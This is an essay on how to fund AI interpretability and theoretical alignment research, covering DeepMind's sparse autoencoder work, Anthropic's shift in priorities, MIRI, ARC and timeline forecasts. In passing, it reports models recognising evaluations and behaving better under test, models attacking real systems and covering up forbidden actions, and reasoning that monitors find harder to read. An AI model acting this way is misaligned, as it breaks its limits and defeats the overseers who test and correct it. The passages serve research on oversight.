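Google DeepMind describes a project that the rule might have ended, since it allows only four weeks: two weeks plus one two-week extension. Christina Lu led the project, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and it began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. Eventually they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. This led to practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate.

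Nanda's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had needed a proxy task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has excellent taste in problems and early access to new models, where there is more to find. It says most readers don't have these advantages. That is fair, but it leaves researchers to judge their own taste, and people with poor taste may not know it.

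### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team had reason to worry about getting absorbed in unproductive research. In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study them further. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts seem to be mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each component would represent one thing a person could understand.

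The team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and decided in 2025 to make them a lower priority, so the main effort lasted about a year. The decision followed a practical test in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better.

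Other results supported the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, though they could not rule out that sparse autoencoders were useful elsewhere. The two studies were not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

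Before these tests, the team had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activations with a given number of components. Better designs improved that score, but the team didn't know how low the error had to be for the technique to be useful. In hindsight, Google DeepMind says it learned little in the first six months about whether the idea would work. The improving scores could easily have satisfied a funder with yearly milestones, so the team needed a better test more than an earlier review.

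The team later made a broader change and stopped trying to fully explain how a network works. It had found the field's progress towards that goal disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and most methods worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

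One case from Anthropic particularly impressed the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's group subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them across the field.

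The team still regards sparse autoencoders as a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person. It would still welcome research on using them to find hidden goals. The team's skills also carried over to the new work. It doesn't want everyone to abandon complete reverse-engineering, which it calls one bet among several, and it says its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

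### Objections to the pragmatic approach

The most detailed objection came four days later from Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was speaking only for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to fail with some warning, while a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working at any time.

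Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit, a small part of a network thought to produce some behaviour, is enough to explain it. One way is to disable the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is impressive progress, although the group trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, which is easier than explaining an existing model.

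Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to measure improvement, but a sceptical funder could take it as a reason to stop funding the research.

Commenters on the two essays disagreed partly about how long to wait for results. One supporter of ambitious work said an agenda should count as "promising" if it could produce results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but particularly values results within two to five. People can therefore agree about how much progress an agenda has made and still disagree about whether to continue it.

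A commenter called Richard objected to this style of reasoning. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. Google DeepMind had anticipated the objection and conceded that undirected science might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs. But it argued that many researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on other work. That argument depends on how researchers currently divide their time, which the team admits is hard to tell.

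### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team pursued reverse-engineering for longer. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described their hope of recovering a model's workings much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, with more focus on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The original agenda was therefore the main focus for about four years before the shift began, close to the length of an HHMI appointment in the 1990s.

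The reasons differed from Google DeepMind's. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the explanation concerns new demands on the team. Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and the company needed to know why. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported a decline in how much information its monitors could get from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. People need tools that examine a model's internal workings more if they can't rely on what it writes.

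*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from the same team, shows how far away the original goal still was. It describes two obstacles to reading a network like a program. Single neurons contribute to several unrelated features. And even with a perfect list of features, the network would contain strong connections between features that never interact in practice, so someone reading its wiring would infer functions that don't exist. The researchers trained a single-layer model to study these connections. The paper came out in August 2026, so some basic work on the old agenda continued well into the year of the shift.

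Anthropic also kept a place for basic science about how models think and generalise, and one newer line of this work already has practical uses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction fails unless the description carries real information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

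The announcement is too recent to have attracted much published criticism, but two months earlier Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had made a case for the older approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence that networks jumble concepts together, and re-examined an image model that had helped convince researchers that they do. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed easy to interpret. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

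If Cammarata is right, two leading teams turned away from full reverse-engineering just as it was becoming easier, which would be a partial false kill. It's too early to say, because clear neurons are only a first step towards explaining how a whole network behaves, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

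### Who can afford to stop

In both cases, the organisation redirected the work and kept the team. The researchers could publish a disappointing result about their own method and start on something else the next month, with the same colleagues and computers. Google DeepMind says its team has a lot of autonomy and didn't change course to prove itself useful to the company. This is closer to HHMI's freedom to change topic than to a cancelled grant.

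A researcher on a one-year grant is in a harder position. They may have to apply for more money after about nine months, and the application will look better if the original idea seems to be working. If they conclude in month eight that it doesn't work, they may lose their income by saying so. A year is long enough for many two-week explorations, but it may be too short to judge a whole technique. Google DeepMind, with a full team, needed about a year to judge sparse autoencoders.

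A one-year grant can therefore make a researcher slower to admit failure and less willing to try something difficult. Researchers would be less slow to admit failure if the funder promised to consider a new project from them on equal terms. A longer grant would help with both problems, as long as the researcher could change direction without asking permission.

### Can experts tell which proposals are good?

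A funder outside these companies usually has to decide from a proposal or a short record of work. Agreement among several experts is some reassurance, but they may agree only because they share a taste for clear writing or familiar methods. Those qualities may have little to do with whether the research succeeds.

How often experts agree puts only loose limits on how accurate they are. Suppose two experts pick the more promising proposal from each of many pairs, and one proposal in every pair eventually turns out better. They agree on 80% of the pairs, and where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could then be anywhere from 10%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 90%, if they are right every time they agree. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the agreement rate alone. To find it, someone would have to record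 experts' choices now, make sure that some of the less popular proposals also get funding, and compare the results several years later.

Specialists in sparse autoencoders were wrong about their own technique, which is a reason for caution. Nanda's team had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team would also have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as "this is a test". In both cases, a fairly simple experiment was more informative than the experts' expectations.

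An early review can look at some results as well as the proposal, which should make the reviewer's job easier when the work includes a good test. But a bad test can be worse than none. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly tell themselves to lie. It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

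The team thinks the available tests for some problems are so limited that researchers should usually wait for more capable models before studying them. Theoretical agendas may produce nothing that can be tested on a model for years, so their funders have to rely much more on expert opinion.

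## What have long-running theoretical alignment agendas produced?

Four theoretical alignment agendas have run for years and produced new mathematics, but no AI developer appears to use any of it to align a deployed model. One is the "agent foundations" work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit. Another is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a non-profit, and the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth lead the other two. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) asked twelve experts to judge MIRI's agenda, which had produced nothing that could be tested on a model.

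| Agenda | Began | Main support | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | 2013 | Private donors, then Open Philanthropy grants of one to three years | How should an ideal reasoner think and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about? |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 2018 | MIRI, later the Israeli non-profit ALTER | Can someone prove that a learning system will do what its user wants? |
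| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | About 2020 | Small grants to an individual, mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund | Do different minds end up with the same concepts? |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | 2021–22 | Philanthropic grants | Can an algorithm explain a network well enough to predict its rare failures? |

### MIRI's market for mathematical beliefs

One problem in agent foundations was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, every digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed a particular digit may still want to estimate the probability that it is a 7.

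MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose it charged 15 cents for a share in each new digit of a number being a 7, but only a tenth of the digits were 7s. A trader who sold one share per digit would gain 5 cents on average, or $50,000 over a million digits. The price therefore has to settle at 10 cents, unless a quick program can find a pattern in the digits. In that case, the prices have to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone proves it exists.

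"Logical Induction" shows that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it guarantees good probabilities only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. Its four technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four papers closely, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

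Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making AI safe, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

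MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were little evidence against the agenda, because a good agenda would have received them too. The argument is awkward for a funder because it would excuse almost any bad review. It also became less convincing the following year, when an outside expert was very impressed.

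Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 instead. It wasn't confident in its assessment of the research, partly because few people were qualified to judge it. It also valued MIRI's early writing about alignment and its record of drawing researchers into the field. It expected to stop funding MIRI after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

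But in 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant early and gave much more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Logical induction had been one of the five results in 2016, but MIRI hadn't written it up yet, so only Christiano and Dewey had reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. The foundation's advisers were still skeptical on balance. The new review mainly persuaded the foundation that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

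The later decisions relied less on detailed reviews. For its 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. It gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant, which MIRI (2020) called its largest to date. Together with the remainder of an earlier grant, the 2020 grant covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

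| Year | Grant | Length | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong reservations, but doubts about them |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | One expert's praise for logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Committee's judgment |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Two years | Committee's judgment |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. HHMI reviews leniently at first and more strictly later. Open Philanthropy roughly reversed that order, starting with a demanding review and then making larger grants that depended less on new technical evidence.

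### MIRI stops its own research

The grants were for general support, so MIRI could change direction without asking its funders. In 2017 it started new, more engineering-heavy research, which became its largest focus. One aim was to find a different basis for building AI, so that people could understand and align a system without relying on today's machine-learning methods. MIRI kept most of this work private.

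In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI reported that its central project had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its leaders no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Nate Soares, the executive director, didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

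This was close to a strict review at year three, except that the researchers did it themselves. A year earlier they had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, so an outside funder relying on their reports might have let the work continue. MIRI had already secured two years of money, which probably made it easier to admit failure.

MIRI continued the agent foundations work on a smaller scale. The team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. At the end of June the agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI praised its "stellar work" but said that Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant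 results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

Disbanding the team also took up research time. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussing the decision, and later applying for grants and looking for a job, had taken up much of the first half of the year. More than a month after leaving, Demski still had no funding, whereas an investigator leaving HHMI would have had two more years of support.

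MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and called on governments to suspend the most advanced AI research.

### Kosoy's theory of partial knowledge

The goal of Kosoy's agenda is a learning algorithm that, under stated assumptions, provably does what its user wants. One obstacle is that standard theories of learning usually assume the learner's list of possible worlds includes the true one. A real AI system is much smaller than the world around it, so its list can't include a complete and accurate description of that world.

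Kosoy and Alex Appel's answer, published in 2020, is infra-Bayesianism. It allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, suppose every second digit in a stream of ones and zeros is a one, while the others follow a rule too complicated for the learner. The hypothesis "every second digit is a one" is true even though it leaves the other digits unspecified.

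The learner judges each choice by the worst result its hypothesis allows. Suppose a bet costs 80 cents and pays $1 if a certain digit is a one. On the predictable digits, the learner gains 20 cents whatever the others turn out to be, so it takes the bet. On the other digits, it could lose 80 cents, so it declines. The learner can therefore use what it knows about the predictable digits without guessing the others.

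MIRI named this framework among its most interesting public work of 2020 because it seemed to apply to so many problems in the theory of reasoning. MIRI was not a neutral judge, since Kosoy was one of its research associates. The framework may be a better starting point for future proofs, but it doesn't prove that any system is safe.

One of the papers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was also by Kosoy. It was an unfinished draft and received very mixed reviews. A journal published a revised version in 2020, five years after the draft. This shows how unfinished such work can look when it is reviewed early, though publication doesn't make the work useful for alignment.

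### Wentworth's test for shared concepts

Wentworth hypothesizes that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts, such as "tree". If so, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals.

Wentworth and David Lorell worked out conditions under which two minds must share a concept. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each watch a different thousand flips of the same biased coin. Each can closely estimate the bias from their own flips, and once someone knows the bias, Ann's flips give no further information about Ben's.

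Suppose an alien explains the connection between the two sets of flips with some other quantity, M. According to the theorem, M must contain the bias. The proof is short in the ideal case, where either set of flips reveals the bias exactly. Once M is known, the two sets are independent of each other. But each set still reveals the bias, so the bias must be independent of itself, which is possible only if M fixes its value.

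Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions of the result for concepts that meet the conditions only approximately. But the result assumes that the two minds agree about the probabilities of what they observe. Someone would still have to show that the concepts people care about meet the conditions, and then find those concepts in a real AI system.

In 2023, about three years into the agenda, Leon Lang and two colleagues published a detailed outside review. They wrote out formal proofs of several results and criticized the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. Wentworth continued the agenda and did most of his work with Lorell after the review. Both this agenda and Kosoy's were still mainly theoretical in 2025.

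### Can ARC explain a neural network?

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so during testing. ARC (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. All three occur together once in 10¹⁸ runs, too rarely to measure by running the system repeatedly. But someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one from about a million runs and multiply the results.

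ARC hopes an algorithm can find such structure automatically, in a form that may be too complicated for people to read. Developers would then train the system to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. The estimate must never rely on the assumption that a system's untested behavior resembles its tested behavior, because a deceptive system might behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Good behavior on a hundred inputs would, by itself, count as almost no evidence about behavior on the others.

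ARC's main result so far concerns a simpler question, the average output of a network with random weights. A typical unit in a network adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A person can calculate this directly, but estimating it by sampling takes about 3,400 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

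For a whole network, ARC's method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers passing through it. It starts with averages and spreads, then adds finer statistics, called cumulants, to improve accuracy. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a theorem for this approach that applies on average over random weights as the layers become very wide.

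This is an advance on a precisely stated problem, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Training adds structure, and the algorithm would need an explanation of that structure to make good estimates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Another part of the plan, detecting when a system does well for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it precisely.

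The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The explanation lies in world history, so ARC has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But if ARC accepts too many brute facts, "the model behaves nicely when asked" could become one of them, and the explanation would leave out any deception behind that behavior. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which brute facts to accept.

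In 2026, ARC replied that it no longer needs to draw one. It now tries to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside. Its algorithm should prioritize simple facts, such as a common pair of names, over a complicated one such as "this model always behaves nicely". The answer is clearer than anything ARC had in 2025, but also more ambitious, and ARC has yet to show that it works on a trained network. By then, Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to judge it.

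Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and was still there in November. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of success before AI makes ARC's work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

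ARC also has a clear next milestone, explaining a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo. Replying to comments on the essay, Christiano said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that it would give up on a method that scaled less well than training itself. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. These tests make ARC much easier to review than MIRI was in 2016, because a funder can check whether an estimate beats sampling without judging whether the whole plan will work.

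### What would a strict review at year three have stopped?

Reviewers would have stopped all of these agendas if they had wanted evidence of safer AI systems by year three, but might have kept most of them if they had wanted original mathematics instead. The table lists MIRI's 2017 research separately because MIRI made a separate decision about it.

| Research | Year three | What a reviewer would have seen | What came later |
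|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2016 | Mostly unimpressive papers, and logical induction not yet written up | Further theory, then the team's departure in 2024 |
| MIRI's 2017 research | 2020 | Slow, mostly private work | MIRI made it a low priority |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2021 | Infra-Bayesianism, about a year old | More theory |
| Natural abstractions | 2023 | A critical outside review | Most of the results on shared concepts |
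| Heuristic explanations | 2024–25 | An unclear plan and a skeptical departing researcher | Better estimates for random networks |

MIRI already had the logical induction result in 2016, so stopping agent foundations research that year wouldn't have prevented it. Stopping might have prevented later work such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism might also have come later or not at all, since MIRI supported Kosoy at the time.

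Open Philanthropy could have saved about $14 million by making no grants after 2016. Much of that money probably paid for the 2017 research, which MIRI's leaders abandoned, so the saving looks worthwhile if only research results count. But MIRI had other donors and a budget of about $2 million a year before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Without the foundation's money, it would probably have shrunk or grown more slowly, and might still have pursued both lines of research.

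MIRI also trained or employed people who later did more practical work. Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Both might have entered the field anyway. But Open Philanthropy cited the supply of researchers as a reason for its first grant to MIRI, and that reason has held up better than the case for agent foundations.

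ARC is the best example of what a strict review might have lost. Eric Neyman wrote in ARC's 2025 update that the year brought its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since he first worked there as an intern in 2022. The faster progress came mostly from choosing a more specific goal, which was to estimate a network's outputs better than random sampling can. A funder that judged the agenda by the state of its plan at the end of 2024 might have stopped it just before this improvement. But a demanding review might also have pushed ARC to choose a clear goal sooner. It is too early to say that stopping ARC then would have been a false kill, because the new results will matter much more if they extend to trained networks.

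### Do these problems need decades?

The 2016 reviewers' doubts about the relevance of agent foundations to deep learning now look well founded. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, and the agenda has had little visible influence on how developers train them. Its problems could still be important, since a theory of ideal reasoning could matter more for systems much more capable than today's, but someone would have to connect the theory to how people build those systems.

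Defenders of this research say that such a theory takes a long time and that few other people are working on it. When the agent foundations team left MIRI, one commenter on the announcement called such theoretical research one of the most likely sources of the progress needed before superintelligence. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with its decision to put policy first. In a note on the new strategy, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce frameworks for regulation.

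MIRI's leaders seem to agree with the defenders on how hard the problem is. They stopped supporting the team because they expected too little time, and they now want governments to create more. Another commenter asked why MIRI would campaign for extra time but stop funding research that could use it. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in that agenda to support it themselves.

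This is a reasonable position, but it makes MIRI's decision weak evidence about what patient funding could achieve. Someone who expects powerful AI in 40 years could accept MIRI's account of its progress and still fund the work.

Christiano makes a different argument for starting early. Christiano puts a 20–30% chance on today's methods for aligning and controlling AI breaking down before AI is broadly better than people. Developers might then have only months or a few years to find a replacement while also dealing with emergencies, and theoretical work done now could give them a head start. As evidence that people can think usefully so far ahead, Christiano cites a 2016 essay that predicted the general form of today's systems fairly well. But predicting what kind of system people will build is easier than inventing a way to align it, and Christiano gives ARC's own approach only about a one-in-ten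 chance. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Why four agendas are a weak test

Four agendas are too few to tell us much about the value of patience. Suppose they succeed or fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of eventually solving its problem, all four will fail about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each has a 1% chance, all four will fail about 96% of the time. Someone who thought these two chances equally likely, and then saw all four agendas fail, should favor the lower one by only about 59 to 41. So far, none of the four has definitely failed.

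The agendas aren't independent of one another. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before reviewing its papers. If people in this small group share a mistaken idea about which problems matter, several agendas could fail for the same reason.

There is also no comparison group. To measure the effect of patience, a funder would need to find similar agendas that lost their funding at year three and follow what their researchers did next. Open Philanthropy's grants don't provide this comparison, because the foundation kept funding MIRI after a poor review. Nobody knows what the same $14.6 million would have produced if the foundation had spread it over 30 new researchers and dropped most of them after a year.

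People also disagree about what would count as success. All four agendas have produced original theorems, but none has had much effect on deployed AI systems. MIRI judges its research by whether it prevents a global disaster, a standard that almost all alignment research has so far failed to meet. ARC's standard of beating random sampling is much easier to check, but ARC could meet it on many kinds of network without making any AI system safer.

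Failed research is also hard to study because people seldom explain publicly why it failed. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so outsiders can't tell whether the theory was wrong or a different team could have made it work. When the agent foundations team left, a commenter asked for an explanation of what had gone wrong there too.

ARC has been more open and supported Matolcsi in publishing criticisms of its plan. But although Matolcsi offered soon after joining to describe the agenda publicly, he put it off for more than a year because he never felt he understood Christiano's thinking well enough. A funder with a few days to review the agenda would have been even less likely to understand it.

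These four agendas are well known partly because they lasted long enough, or had enough support, for people to write about them. A researcher who made no progress on a theory during a one-year grant and then took another job may have left no record to count.

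## Do short AI timelines undercut patient funding?

An alignment theory that takes ten years to develop can't help with systems built within five. If each year brings a chance h that any later result will be too late to be useful, an agenda that needs n years finishes in time with probability (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of running out of time (h) | Three-year agenda finishes in time | Ten-year agenda finishes in time | How many times more valuable the ten-year result must be |
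|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | 12 |

The last column assumes that the two agendas cost the same and are equally likely to work given enough time. At 10% a year, the slower agenda is the better choice if its result would be a little more than twice as valuable as the faster one's, which is easy to believe for a deep theory. At 30%, it would have to be twelve times as valuable.

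The deadline also affects whether exploring is worthwhile in the earlier example based on Manso's model. In that example, trying the new method lowers the researcher's expected successes by 0.2 now and raises them by an average of 0.06 in every later period. If a period is a year and there is no other end date, the researcher can expect (1 − h)/h later years. Trying the new method is therefore worthwhile only if 0.06 × (1 − h)/h is more than 0.2, so h must be below about 23%.

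That limit depends on how long one attempt takes. If an attempt took three months instead of a year, exploring would be worthwhile until the yearly chance of running out of time reached about 65%. Sharing methods also raises the limit, to about 55% if four researchers could use a method after one of them had spent a year trying it. So a near deadline is a good reason to prefer experiments that finish quickly, but a much weaker reason to punish the ones that fail. A funder who expects only a few more useful years can still pay for risky three-month projects and forgive most of the failures.

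### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term". He thought that if AI companies were close to a system that could learn as people do, it made little sense for them to train skills into their models one by one. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

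The speed of progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research also contributed. METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research more productive if the supply of chips and data stayed fixed. If they could, each improvement would speed up the next, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is still too weak for high confidence.

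In the most urgent forecast, Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Implied yearly chance | Ten-year agenda finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without any slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year | 33% | 2% |
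| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 28% | Under 4% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | 20% | 11% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | 5% | 60% |

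The figures in the last two columns are based on a constant yearly chance over the years each forecast covers, extended to ten years, with Patel's "by 2030" counted as even odds. They are rough because the yearly chance will probably change. If an intelligence explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's two forecasts together suggest about a 10% chance each year until 2029 and about 4% each year after that.

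None of these events is exactly the deadline for alignment research. For example, Kokotajlo also thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. That could end the period when human theorists are useful, or it could give their theories millions of AI readers.

Forecasters' recent mistakes are a reason to lean towards the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. But predicting the next 18 months of an existing trend is easier than predicting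 the year when AI can do everything, so a good record at the first doesn't guarantee much about the second.

### The case for quick work

If h is 20% or more, most ten-year agendas will finish too late. Theorists funded to work on problems with no immediate use could instead be monitoring current models, testing them for deception or helping governments write rules. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar choice when it turned towards work that could produce useful results within 18 months.

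Supporters of quick work also argue that it does more good per dollar if timelines are short. They think short timelines are more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. The near future is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering separately how likely each timeline is and how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline came true. Suppose a funder sees a 60% chance that the decisive systems arrive before a ten-year program can finish. A quick project would do one unit of good whenever they arrive, while the long program would do none unless it finishes first. To match the quick project's expected value, the long program has to do 2.5 units of good if it finishes in time. If the quick project would do twice as much good when the systems arrive early, the long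 program has to do 4 units.

But some quick work becomes outdated. If the quick project is so specific to today's models that it is useless in the slow case, the long program has to do only 1.5 units of good. Work tied to a particular technique can become outdated fast. Google DeepMind, for example, moved away from sparse autoencoders after focusing on them for about a year. The balance between quick and patient work may depend as much on how long the quick results stay useful as on timeline forecasts.

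### What if timelines turn out to be long?

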